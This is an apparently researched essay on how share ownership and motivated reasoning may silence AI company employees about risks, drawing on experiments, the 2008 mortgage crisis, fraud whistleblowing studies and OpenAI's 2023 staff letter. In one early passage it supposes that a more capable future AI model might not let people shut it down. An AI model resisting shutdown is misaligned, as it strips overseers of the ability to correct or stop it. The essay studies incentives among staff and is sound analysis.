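
*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with a total of 1,714 participants. They had to identify visual patterns, and were less accurate when a pattern meant they might receive an electric shock or lose money. This bias was stronger when the patterns were more ambiguous. Higher pay for accuracy reduced it only in tasks where effort could make the pattern clearer. That would explain the wheat result, since studying a price chart for longer doesn't reveal the future price.

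In a similar experiment on legal roles, Engel and Glockner (2014, *Role Induced Bias in Court*) had participants act as prosecutors or defence counsel, then asked them to predict the court's ruling. Their predictions still favoured the side they had represented, even though they no longer held the role and expected a substantial payment for accuracy.

For AI companies, this suggests that rewarding accuracy would help with questions that more testing can answer, such as whether a model can find a certain kind of security hole. It would help much less with whether a far more capable successor would let people shut it down, because no test of today's model can settle that. The case for slowing development depends largely on questions that current tests can't settle.

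Engelmann and colleagues found no wishful thinking, however, when the patterns signalled monetary gains instead of losses. This partly conflicts with Mayraz's experiment, in which the students could only gain, and nobody has a settled explanation for the difference. If losses do matter more, an employee's bias should grow once they start to think of the shares as money they already have. Ines would then be more biased at the listing, with $3.6 million on paper, than on the day she was hired, when the grant was only a promise.

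Wishful thinking about losses can also occur without a stake in shares. A catastrophe caused by AI would be far worse for Tomas than a fall in the share price, so fear alone could lead him to overlook signs that a catastrophe was coming. Fear could have the same effect on a journalist or a regulator who owned no stock, so comparing employees with outsiders would not reveal it.

### From a few pounds to several million dollars

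Students could earn at most £12 from the price of wheat, while Tomas holds $16 million in equity, and the bias cannot grow in proportion to the money. Assuming a student's uncertainty about the price has a standard deviation of £1,500, the £226 shift implies that Mayraz's optimism term is about 0.1 per pound at stake. For a yes-or-no question, the model then multiplies the odds of the welcome answer by e^(0.1 × stake in pounds). A £10 stake would turn even odds into 2.7 to 1, which is believable. A £100 stake would turn them into 22,000 to 1, which is not believable, because people who bet £100 on a horse do not become that sure it will win.

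In the model, the bias depends on how much people care about the money. The second million matters less than the first, so the bias presumably levels off at some point, but the experiments don't show where. Mayraz halved the stake in a few sessions, and the gap was £260 instead of £495, but there were too few participants to tell whether the difference was real.

Other differences between the laboratory and an AI company probably make the bias stronger in the company. A student could earn up to £5 for an accurate forecast, against £12 from the price itself, while an employee usually earns nothing extra for judging a risk correctly. The students also learned their earnings within the hour, whereas an AI researcher may wait years for feedback, and even then a disaster that had a 10% chance of happening will usually not have occurred. Babcock and colleagues doubted that experience would remove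 the bias even in people who regularly go to court, because someone who loses can blame an unfair judge.

Employees also chose their jobs. Mayraz discusses a 1968 study by the psychologists Robert Knox and James Inkster, which found that people at a racetrack became more confident in a horse after betting on it. Bettors have both their money and their judgement to defend, as does someone who gave up another career to build AI. Choice can also have the opposite effect. Some people join AI companies because they are worried about the technology, and believing it is safe would mean giving up their reason for joining.

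Age and years of experience made no difference to the answers of Moore's auditors, so expertise may not protect AI companies' staff from bias either. Better information looks more likely to help. Mayraz points out that people with a lot at stake have reason to invest in it, and that it would shrink their bias even if they sought it for other reasons. AI companies do spend heavily on testing their models. Their employees also have months to think and can read critics who list the weaknesses of the company's case, something Mayraz's students had to do for themselves. But the employees spend their days with colleagues who hold the same shares, while the students made their forecasts alone. Research on mortgage bankers before the 2008 crash offers evidence on whether people in such groups correct or reinforce one another's optimism.

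Even a modest bias can decide whether someone speaks. Suppose Tomas would warn the public if he put the risk of extinction above 5%, and his shares lower his estimate by two percentage points. If he would otherwise have said 10%, he now says 8% and still speaks, but if he would have said 6%, he now says 4% and doesn't think a warning is needed. This bias would mainly silence moderately worried employees and leave the most alarmed as willing to speak as before.

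## Mortgage bankers before the 2008 crash and a model of shared denial

In a large company, somebody will usually notice what the others have missed, so colleagues could correct one another's optimism. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) sets out a mathematical model of when they reinforce that optimism instead. In the model, denial spreads because colleagues who ignore bad news make the situation worse, which makes it harder to face. This happens even though nobody bullies dissenters or gains anything by agreeing with the majority.

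### How denial spreads

The people in the model work on a joint project. Each of them chooses either to carry on, which takes some effort, or to stop. Carrying on counts as 1 and stopping as 0, and each person eventually receives:

value of the project × [α × own choice + (1 − α) × average choice of the others]

Here α is the share of a person's payoff that depends on their own choice, and the remaining 1 − α depends on everyone else's. Before choosing, everyone sees the same signal. With probability q it is good news and the project's value is H; otherwise it is bad news and the value is L. If L is negative, continuing after bad news does damage, and the group would do best if everyone stopped.

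Each person can face bad news or deny it. Denial means forgetting the news or explaining it away, then carrying on as if it had been good. Denial is tempting because it lets people wait for the outcome with hope instead of dread, but it leads them to make a bad decision.

In an invented example, Marta trades mortgage securities at a bank, and there is a 90% chance of good news. If everyone keeps buying mortgages, each trader gains $100,000 after good news and loses $100,000 after bad news. Only 20% of that gain or loss depends on the trader's own purchases. Buying takes work that Marta would pay $10,000 to avoid. While she waits, each dollar she expects to gain or lose gives her 25 cents' worth of hope or dread.

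Suppose the news is bad. Denying it costs Marta $30,000, made up of $10,000 in work and $20,000 in losses on her own purchases. What she gets in return depends on her colleagues:

- If they face the news and stop buying, a realistic Marta expects to gain and lose nothing. In denial she expects to gain $100,000, which is worth $25,000 in hope. That is less than denial costs, so she faces the news too.
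- If they deny the news and keep buying, a realistic Marta expects to lose $80,000 through their purchases. In denial she expects to gain $80,000, because she knows that traders like her ignore bad news and so trusts good news only as far as the original 90% odds. The difference of $160,000 is worth $40,000 in extra hope and avoided dread, so she denies the news.

The table gives her total payoff after bad news, including her feelings.

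| | Colleagues stop | Colleagues carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Marta faces the news | $0 | −$100,000 |
| Marta denies the news | −$5,000 | −$90,000 |

Everyone would be better off in the top left corner, but traders who find themselves in the bottom right have no reason to leave it one at a time. Both situations can persist when Bénabou's central inequality holds:

(1 − q) × (H − L) < (1 − α) × (−L)

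The left side is the hope that habitual deniers lose because they can't fully trust good news. The right side is the damage that colleagues do by carrying on, which a person in denial does not have to see. For Marta, the left side is 0.1 × $200,000 = $20,000 and the right side is 0.8 × $100,000 = $80,000. The $60,000 difference is how much more denial improves her expectations when her colleagues are in denial too ($160,000 instead of $100,000).

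The inequality makes shared denial possible only if people also care enough about hope and dread. On Marta's desk, the same traders could settle into either realism or denial if the hope or dread attached to each expected dollar is worth between about 19 and 30 cents to them. Below that range they all accept the news, and above it they all deny it. If Marta worked alone and bore the whole loss, denial would cost her $110,000 and give her the same $25,000 in hope, so she would accept the news.

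Bénabou calls this mechanism Mutually Assured Delusion. It reverses when L is above zero, because colleagues who carry on are then helping, which makes the bad news easier to accept. One of Bénabou's examples of this case is ordinary mortgage lending in a mild recession, when lending is still worth doing and a little excess optimism among the staff does no harm.

In the model, people weigh hope against the consequences of mistakes, but Mayraz's wheat experiment gave some reason to doubt that they do. Bénabou therefore also works out a version in which nobody distorts anything, and people simply choose whether to learn the news. Colleagues who choose not to learn it make everyone's future riskier, which makes the news more frightening to learn, so ignorance spreads in much the same way. In an AI company, this could mean that nobody gets round to running a safety test.

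### Shares, managers and bad news

Shares tie an employee's wealth to what everyone else in the company does, so they increase 1 − α. Bénabou expects this to make shared denial more likely, especially among people who cannot easily sell or leave. Tomas's lack of influence made the share price a weak reason for deliberate silence, but it makes motivated reasoning easier. His own mistakes barely change the value of his shares, so he loses little by being wrong.

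In a second application of the model, investors hold an asset they cannot sell until later, such as a stake in a start-up. The more they hold, the larger the loss they must admit to themselves if they accept bad news, and the more likely they are to keep investing. Unvested equity and shares under a lock-up put employees in a similar position. If Bénabou is right, employees should find it easier to face bad news once they have sold their shares.

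The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Bénabou notes that its employees held an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in its stock, and most never moved their money out, although they could have at nearly any time. At the investment bank Bear Stearns, employees held 30% of the stock until the last day. These figures are only weak evidence of denial. Employees who knew their company was in trouble would presumably have sold, but many people leave their pensions alone out of habit, and some hold their employer's stock out of loyalty.

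Employees usually depend more on their managers' decisions than managers do on theirs, so attitudes to bad news mostly spread from managers to staff. Staff find denial more attractive when their manager carries on despite the news, and find the news easier to face when their manager faces it.

Someone who brings bad news to a group in denial will often fail to persuade it. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the Trojan prophet whom nobody believed. Suppose a colleague reminds Marta's desk of the bad news after they have all bought. Each trader loses hope worth $20,000 and suffers dread worth $25,000, and nobody recovers any money, so they have good reason not to listen. A warning before they buy could save each of them $90,000, but only if they all act on it. A trader who stops alone ends up $10,000 worse off than one who carries on with the rest. A realist on such a desk could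 reasonably conclude that speaking up is pointless, so shared denial can also silence people who do not share it.

The same traders would vote to protect the messenger if asked before the news arrived. Denial makes each of them $90,000 worse off in the 10% of cases where the news is bad. In the other 90%, they lose $5,000 worth of hope because they can't be sure that the good news is real, which brings the average loss to $13,500. Bénabou uses this to explain why organisations set up whistleblower protections and appoint devil's advocates in advance, even though they may resent both later.

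### What mortgage managers did with their own homes

When Bénabou published the model, nobody had formally studied motivated reasoning across a whole firm or market. But the model suggests a way to tell denial from pretence. Bankers who only pretended to be confident should have behaved differently when their employer wasn't watching.

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) applied this idea to securitisation, the business of pooling mortgages and selling investors claims on the payments. Across 20 large American metropolitan areas, house prices doubled between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30%. The researchers used public records to trace the homes that people in the business bought and sold for themselves. Someone who expected a crash would have had good reason to sell a second home beforehand and even better reason not to buy one.

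They drew 400 people from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in early 2006, deliberately including many from the firms most involved in the crisis. Most were middle managers, with titles such as vice president or managing director, whose work included pricing and trading mortgage securities. The researchers compared them with two other groups of 400:

- stock analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders, and who worked for similar financial firms and also enjoyed rising pay
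- lawyers outside property law, matched to the managers by age and location

If the managers had known a crash was coming, they should have sold homes beforehand or at least avoided buying. They should also have earned better returns on their homes and spent cautiously relative to incomes that were about to fall. Cheng and his co-authors found little sign of any of this.

| | Securitisation managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
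|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Second homes bought, or moves to a more expensive home, in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Average price of homes bought in 2004–2006, as a multiple of income | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Effect of buying and selling on returns, 2000–2010, in percentage points | −3.8 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The last row compares each group's actual returns with what its members would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. After adjusting for age, the managers' trading cost them 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts' did, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. The gap between the managers and the lawyers could have arisen by chance.

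The managers bought more than the analysts in 2004, 2005 and 2006. The difference was clearest in 2005, the middle of the boom, while chance could explain the differences in the other two years. In 2004 and 2005 the gap was wider in Southern California than in New York, where prices rose and fell much less. The managers therefore seem to have been most confident where they had most reason to worry, although the Californian comparison includes only 52 people.

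Trading their own homes cost managers who issued and sold mortgage securities about six percentage points more than it cost managers who invested in those securities. This fits the laboratory finding that people come to believe the case they argue for others, though optimists may also be more likely to choose sales jobs.

The researchers tested several reasons why managers might have bought homes even if they expected a crash. Managers did not shift more of the risk to lenders by borrowing a larger share of the price than the other groups. They also did not favour states where a lender cannot pursue a defaulting borrower's other assets. They sold somewhat more homes than the analysts in 2007 and 2008, but mainly after losing their jobs. Some may have bet against housing in ways that property records would not show, such as short-selling housebuilders' shares.

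### Sincere error or knowing silence

People who knowingly stay silent about a risk still act on what they know when their own money is at stake. The managers instead bought homes, so most of them were probably wrong about house prices rather than hiding what they knew. Their purchases are weaker evidence of how they viewed the riskiest mortgages, since they were not the kind of borrowers who took out those loans. A manager could have known that many of those loans were bad and still expected prices to keep rising.

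Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, reached a similar conclusion about the firms. The firms kept a large stake in the mortgages they handled, and their losses nearly brought down the financial system in 2008. This contradicts the common account of the crisis, in which insiders knowingly sold bad mortgages to outsiders and escaped the losses. The firms' analysts understood what a fall in house prices would do but thought it very unlikely. Bet On It's *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster* highlights an example from the paper. In 2005, the investment bank Lehman Brothers predicted the losses from a "meltdown" in house prices well but gave the meltdown a probability of only 5%.

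The error was probably avoidable. Löffler (2008) applied standard forecasting methods to house prices and found that by 2005 they would have produced stress scenarios worse than the fall that followed. Banks claimed to plan for scenarios of that likelihood. An early draft of the home-purchase study (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012) reported that property lawyers, who knew the housing market but did not work in securitisation, did better with their own homes than the managers.

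Löffler suggests that either risk managers failed to use the methods they had, or bank managers overruled them. In the second case, some people inside the banks saw the danger but failed to persuade the managers.

The most senior executives may have known more than their staff. *Anticipating the Financial Crisis* (Peydró, Akin and Marin, 2016) examined bank insiders' sales of their own banks' shares in the 15 months before house prices peaked in 2006. Shares did worse in the crisis at banks whose top five executives had sold unusually large amounts. A one-standard-deviation increase in these executives' sales was associated with a return 7.3 percentage points lower, and 13.3 points lower at banks heavily exposed to property. Sales by middle-ranking officers and independent directors did not predict returns.

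The published version, *Anticipating the financial crisis* (Akin, Marin and Peydró, 2020), adds that executives at the riskier banks did not reduce their banks' exposure to property. *Was the Financial Crisis Anticipated?*, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's summary for general readers, concludes that these executives "were not simply over-optimistic". Executives also sell shares to diversify, and selling some shares does not necessarily mean they expect a collapse. But the pattern is what one would expect if a few people at the top knew something and kept quiet, while the people below them were sincerely mistaken.

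That combination is compatible with Bénabou's model, in which employees' prospects depend on what their leaders do. A leader who knows the risks and carries on therefore pushes employees towards denial just as much as a deluded one does.

### Did the money cause the error?

Sincere error could come from motivated reasoning, but the study of home purchases cannot show that it did. Cheng and his co-authors compared occupations, and they did not know how much stock or bonus pay each manager stood to lose. They say their tests cannot distinguish between the possible reasons why the managers were unaware.

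The optimism may instead have come first. People who expected house prices to keep rising had more reason to go into the mortgage business, and they might have bought the same second homes on a flat salary. The managers' pay could also have affected their purchases without affecting their view of house prices. Their average stated income was 37% higher in the boom than before it, compared with 16% for the analysts, and people who become richer often buy bigger homes. But they do not seem to have expected the higher income to end, since they spent no more cautiously relative to income than the other groups.

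Comparing employees within the same firm better separates the effect of shares from the effect of the work, because managers and analysts at the same bank would have received the same company's stock. At 19 firms that employed both, the managers still bought second homes or more expensive homes more often than the analysts did in 2002–2003 and 2006–2007, although the difference in 2004–2005 was small enough to be chance. This suggests that something about the mortgage business itself influenced the managers, such as its bonuses, its daily conversation or the people it attracted.

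Cheng and his co-authors doubt that changing bankers' pay, for example by giving them more restricted stock, would be enough to prevent another crisis. Foote and his co-authors argue that requiring lenders to keep a stake in their loans does little good if the lenders expect house prices to rise, because they will be happy to keep it.

### Why AI companies are a poor fit

In Bénabou's model, people in denial treat bad news as good. Many employees of AI companies, however, say openly that the technology could be catastrophic. Lehman's analysts gave a meltdown in house prices a 5% chance, while Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. The model implies that such openness from a leader should make it easier for staff to face the danger too, provided the leader also acts on it.

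The model fits better if employees deny their own company's part in the danger. An employee can accept that AI might kill everyone and still believe that a less careful rival would overtake their company if it slowed down, which is a convenient belief for a shareholder. In the model's terms, they accept the bad news but think that L is above zero, and therefore that carrying on is the right response.

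This belief could spread in the way Bénabou describes. An employee who gave it up would have to accept that thousands of colleagues were putting their own families at risk, and that one resignation would hardly change this. That conclusion becomes more painful the more determined the colleagues are to carry on. House prices eventually proved the bankers wrong, but events are unlikely to settle whether this belief is mistaken, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed if one company had stopped.

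Checking whether people sold their own assets worked as a test of bankers' beliefs, but it would reveal much less about AI staff. A banker who expected house prices to fall could save money by selling a home, while an AI employee who expects human extinction gains nothing by selling shares, except the chance to spend the money first. Share sales might reveal that staff fear a smaller disaster, such as an accident that halves the company's value. But employees who keep their shares may trust the company's safety work, or they may think money would be useless in the outcome they fear most.

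## Stock options and whistleblowing at companies that misreported their accounts

The mortgage managers mostly seem to have been wrong about house prices, so they had no warning to withhold. Accounting fraud is a better test of deliberate silence, because at least a few employees usually know that the accounts are false. If equity keeps people quiet, companies whose staff hold more equity should have fewer whistleblowers (employees who report wrongdoing to a regulator, a court or the press).

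Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked for this pattern in 784 shareholder lawsuits accusing 663 companies of false financial reporting between 1996 and 2011. They compared these companies with the others in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay. They measured the stock options each company granted to its rank and file, roughly everyone below the top executives, as a percentage of the company's shares. Unlike a dollar value, this percentage doesn't rise just because false accounts have inflated the share price.

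Posner (2016), summarising the study on a blog of the law firm Cooley, gives the main averages:

| Companies | Options granted to the rank and file, as a share of all stock |
|---|---|
| Never accused of misreporting | 1.62% |
| Accused, before the misreporting began | 2.17% |
| Accused, while the misreporting went on | 2.49% |
| Accused, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Accused, and an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
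| Accused, and no employee blew the whistle | 2.44% |

The last two rows cover the period of misreporting. Both figures are below 2.49%, so they presumably come from a slightly different set of cases. Options that employees had accumulated over the years show the same pattern, covering 3.47% of the stock at companies with a whistleblower and 6.14% at companies without one.

Call and his co-authors suggest that managers use stock options to discourage whistleblowing. Suppose an employee has options to buy shares at $50, and false accounts are holding the price at $60 when it should be $48. If the truth came out, an ordinary shareholder would lose 20%, but the employee would lose the entire $10 gain on each option. By granting more options, a manager gives more employees a reason to keep quiet about the fraud.

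### Whether the options caused the silence

Most of the difference in grants existed before the misreporting began. The accused companies already granted 0.55 percentage points more than the others, and the difference grew by only 0.32 points during the misreporting. Much of the difference therefore seems to reflect the kind of company that gets accused of fraud. For example, a fast-growing company that is short of cash may pay its staff in options and also be under pressure to exaggerate its sales.

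The fall to 1.67% afterwards looks more suspicious, but it has other possible causes. Employees may not want options in a company that has just had a scandal. An accounting rule introduced midway through the study period also made companies count options as an expense, and many then granted fewer.

The comparison between companies with and without whistleblowers has a similar weakness. A large company has more employees who might report a fraud, and it usually grants options over a smaller percentage of its stock, so size alone would produce some of the difference. Researchers can adjust for size, but not for every other factor. If managers and employees like each other, for instance, the managers may grant more options and the employees may be less inclined to report fraud.

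The amounts also look too small for deliberate self-interest to be the whole explanation. Suppose a company is worth $2 billion and has 5,000 employees. At 6.14%, the average employee holds options on about $24,600 of stock, and at 3.47%, about $13,900. If exposure of the fraud cut the share price by 20%, the first employee would lose at most about $2,100 more than the second. Few people willing to risk their career to report a crime would keep quiet for $2,100. The few who know about a fraud may hold much more than the average, since finance managers tend to receive larger grants than warehouse staff. But in that case, it is odd that a manager would give extra options to thousands of employees to silence a few.

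Call and his co-authors describe their evidence as "circumstantial" because they could not observe why anyone stayed silent. In a published discussion of the paper, Richard Sloan also found the evidence puzzling in several respects and asked for research that can rule out other explanations. Rajgopal was less cautious in Columbia Business School's announcement of the study, where he said that even a small increase in stock-based incentives can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing. The study supports the weaker conclusion that fraud was less likely to have a whistleblower at companies with generous option grants.

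It may also understate the effect of options, because it includes only discovered frauds. If options kept everyone at a company quiet and the fraud never came out, that company would be in the comparison group.

### What whistleblowers lost, and what a reward changed

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find who started the events that led to the exposure. By that standard, the Enron whistleblower was a regional edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for it.

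Company management or the board revealed 64 of the frauds. Employees exposed 26 of the other 152, or 17%, more than any other group. Auditors exposed 16, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, exposed 10. Investors who owned the shares exposed only five, while short-sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed an estimated 22. Both groups were outside the company, so better access to information doesn't obviously explain the gap between owners and short-sellers. Owners lose money when a fraud is revealed, and in this sample the share price fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the revelation.

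Employees who spoke up usually faced retaliation. More than a third concealed their identity. Of those whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* found a somewhat lower rate of retaliation, between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers it examined in 2026. A lawyer for James Bingham, an assistant treasurer who exposed fraud at Xerox, said that Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again". If AI companies treated whistleblowers the same way, Tomas could not count on a rival to replace his lost equity.

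Some employees could expect a large payment for reporting fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the American government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such cases are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%), compared with 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14%). Dyck and colleagues found that neither healthcare's heavy regulation nor its companies' fewer layers of management explained the difference. The rewards did not seem to attract baseless accusations, since courts dismissed, or companies settled cheaply, 37% of shareholder lawsuits in healthcare, compared with 58% elsewhere.

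Seven cases is a small sample, but the size of the rewards makes the result believable. The three reward cases that had settled paid $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Jim Alderson, who received the $70 million for exposing the hospital company Quorum, lost his job and lived in five towns over the next ten years. Informers not covered by the Act had few ways to profit from what they knew. Ted Beatty, a management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, began betting against its shares but stopped when he realised this broke insider-trading rules. He then offered his information to a short-seller, who paid nothing, and to a newspaper, which refused to pay.

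Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes later research by Heemin Lee on state versions of the Act, which found that rewards can help deter fraud as well as expose it. In the earlier study, legal protection without a reward had no visible effect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees from dismissal for reporting fraud, but the share of exposed frauds that employees brought to light fell from 18% before the law to 13% after it. This is weak evidence that protection fails, because only five employee cases came after the law. It is consistent with the whistleblowers' own accounts, in which keeping the old job was only one of their problems.

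Money, at least in large amounts, can therefore probably change whether employees speak. That makes the claim about equity more plausible, though the effect of a $35 million reward is weak evidence of what options worth a few thousand dollars would do. At three-quarters of the companies in the fraud study, employees held options worth $6,699 or less on average. OpenAI's average equity pay in 2025 alone was more than 200 times that. If small stakes did discourage whistleblowing in the 1990s, the stakes at AI companies could discourage it much more.

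An AI employee may also have fewer reasons to speak than someone who discovers a fraud. In 35% of the employee cases, the whistleblower seems to have wanted to avoid legal liability for taking part. An engineer who thinks a legal product launch is too dangerous doesn't face that liability, and can't collect a reward if the company has broken no law.

### Evidence that owners speak up

Shares can also give staff a reason to speak up, since owners lose money when the company makes a serious mistake. Freeman, Kruse and Blasi (2010), in *Worker Responses to Shirking under Shared Capitalism*, tested this idea on a milder problem by asking employees what they would do about a colleague who was not working properly. They used a national survey and their own surveys of 14 companies with profit sharing, employee ownership or similar schemes.

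Employees at one company answered the survey before and after a new profit-sharing plan. Over six months, the share of staff eligible for profit sharing rose from 59% to 88%, and the share who said they would probably talk to the colleague rose from 42% to 55%. Hardly anything else in the survey changed, which makes a general change in mood or workforce a less likely explanation. But there was no comparison company, and the share who would tell a manager rose only from 64% to 68%, which could be chance.

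The results for equity were weaker than those for profit sharing. In the national survey, owning the employer's stock or holding options had no clear effect by itself. In the company surveys, people who had received options in the past year were more willing to act, but the size of the grant made no difference. The combined effect of all these schemes was strongest in workplaces with fewer than ten people and small in the largest ones. This research therefore gives little reason to expect shares in a company as large as Anthropic to have much effect. Weltmann, Blasi and Kruse (2015), in *Does Employee Ownership Affect Attitudes and Behaviors?*, add that surveys taken at a single time cannot distinguish the effects of ownership from differences in who becomes an owner.

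Holding stock may make employees more cautious about the risks their company takes. Bova, Kolev and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Executive Employee Ownership and Corporate Risk*, found that companies took less risk when employees below executive level held more stock. Cautious companies may also attract employees who want to hold their stock, but several tests suggested that this explained only a small part of the result. Options seem to encourage risk-taking instead. Chang, Fu and colleagues (2015), in *Non-executive employee stock options and corporate innovation*, found that this was the main reason companies innovated more when ordinary employees held options.

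Stock and options can have opposite effects because an option holder does not share the losses when the stock falls below the option's fixed purchase price. Suppose a share is worth $100, and a risky project has an even chance of taking it to $150 or $40. The average outcome is $95, so a shareholder expects to lose $5. Someone with an option to buy at $100 gains $50 if the project succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, so the project is worth $25 to them on average. The restricted stock units that OpenAI now grants behave like shares, so the study of stock is a better guide to its newer staff than the study of options.

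Newer research on misconduct is also mixed. Wu, Cao and Zhang (2023), in *Do non-executive employees matter in curbing corporate financial fraud?*, compared companies that introduced employee stock ownership plans at different times and concluded that the plans reduced fraud. But studies of fraud can usually count only detected cases, so fraud could also appear to fall because staff kept quiet to protect their shares. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that companies that granted more options to ordinary staff did more to boost their reported profits. They did this by changing how they ran the business, as when a company postpones research spending to meet a quarterly target, rather than through accounting choices. The practice was less common where outsiders watched the company closely.

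Two findings don't fit a simple division in which stock encourages honesty and options discourage it. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* cites an earlier result by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) that stock without restrictions on its sale made whistleblowing less likely. Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety*, found that options for ordinary staff reduced workplace injuries. They used the accounting rule on options to help separate cause from correlation, and ruled out the explanation that staff with options were just less willing to report safety problems.

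Options for chief executives seem to have had the opposite effect on staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are CEOs Encouraged to Take Too Much Risk?* (2020) reports that workplace misconduct became less frequent and less severe after the same rule was introduced. The researchers concluded that chief executives with options have more reason to take risks at their employees' expense. A factory worker who ignores a dangerous machine may lose a hand, but a chief executive who works elsewhere doesn't face that risk. So the effect of a stake seems to depend partly on whether its holder would also suffer the harm.

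### When an owner gains by speaking

The two groups of studies also measured different kinds of speaking up. Freeman and his co-authors asked about speaking to a colleague or manager, which costs shareholders nothing. Call and his co-authors counted reports to regulators and the press, which can cost shareholders a great deal. Equity could make the same person more willing to speak to a colleague or manager and less willing to go to a regulator or the press.

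An owner should prefer to speak if disclosure would reduce the share price by less than silence would. The expected cost of silence is:

chance of trouble × fall in the share price if it happens × fraction of the shares still held by then

The table applies this to invented cases, on the assumption that speaking up prevents the trouble. It leaves out the risk of dismissal, which would favour silence in most of the cases.

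| Problem | Fall if the employee speaks | Chance of trouble if not | Fall if it happens | Shares still held | Expected cost of silence | Owner's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security hole, reported to a manager | 1% | 30% | 20% | 90% | 5.4% | Speak |
| False accounts, shares free to sell | 20% | 60% | 35% | 50% | 10.5% | Stay silent |
| False accounts, shares locked up | 20% | 60% | 35% | 100% | 21% | Speak |
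| AI accident that a month's delay would prevent | 2% | 10% | 50% | 80% | 4% | Speak |
| AI catastrophe that only a long delay would prevent | 20% | 5% | 100% | 50% | 2.5% | Stay silent |

Whether employees benefit from silence about false accounts can depend solely on when they can sell their stock. An employee who can sell before the truth comes out has little reason to reveal it sooner, while one who can't will bear the larger fall in price later. This may be why unrestricted stock discouraged whistleblowing. A lock-up gives staff a reason to avoid bad news before they can sell, but also a reason to prevent any disaster that would happen before then. A six-month lock-up gives them no such reason to prevent an AI catastrophe that is years away.

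In the last row, shareholders cannot lose more than 100% of their investment. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 5% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, and a long delay would remove the risk but reduce the company's value by 20%. The delay would prevent an expected $1 trillion of damage, five times its $200 billion cost to shareholders. But shareholders would lose only $1 trillion in a catastrophe, so the delay saves them an expected $50 billion. It would benefit them only if the chance of catastrophe were above 20%. That threshold would be the same if the damage were $200 trillion, because other people would bear all the extra losses.

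Employees would be among the victims of a large enough catastrophe, but Tomas's calculations showed that one employee's warning barely changes that employee's own chance of survival.

Employees often cannot tell at first which kind of problem they have found. An engineer who notices a model behaving strangely may not know whether fixing it will take a week or a year, and reporting it to a manager costs shareholders almost nothing. The expensive decision comes later, when managers choose what to do about the problem, and they usually own more shares than the engineer does.

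## OpenAI's staff letter of November 2023 and the share sales since

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave while many of them were waiting to sell shares in the company. The board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November. By the following Tuesday, at least 725 of about 770 employees had signed a letter that attacked the board's competence and threatened to resign unless Altman returned, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). He was reinstated by that night.

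At the time, the investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Fortune's *A breakdown of the OpenAI "boardroom coup" that ousted CEO Sam Altman* (2023) notes that the offer was due to end in early December. The previous offer, in the spring, had valued the company at roughly $27 billion, so its value had more than tripled in about half a year. The Information reported that investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. Divided equally among 770 people, $1 billion would be $1.3 million each, although the real amounts were certainly unequal and some sellers were not employees.

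### What staff knew about the sale

The press reported that the sale was in trouble before the letter came out. On the Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price if it did. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) spread the story further. By that night The Information had added that the offer appeared safe, as staff worked to bring back Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who had resigned in protest.

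Anyone following the news that weekend therefore had reason to think the payout depended on Altman. This doesn't show that managers told staff it did.

Board members who voted for the dismissal describe a broader message. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, a May 2024 interview, Helen Toner said that staff heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's return or the destruction of the company. Tasha McCauley testified in *Musk v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports her testimony that board members had heard of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup," so her account of the calls is second-hand. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the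 jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict doesn't settle why staff signed, because the case was about the charitable mission.

### Who said that money mattered

Toner said that some people fell in line because they were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, and others because they loved their team, cared about their work or didn't want to lose their jobs.

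Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire the whole staff, and the letter's threat to leave depended on that offer being real. But DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which summarises reporting by Business Insider, says that current and former employees disliked the idea of joining Microsoft because they thought it slow and bureaucratic and expected to lose money by moving. The threat was therefore partly a bluff, and money was one reason employees did not want to carry it out.

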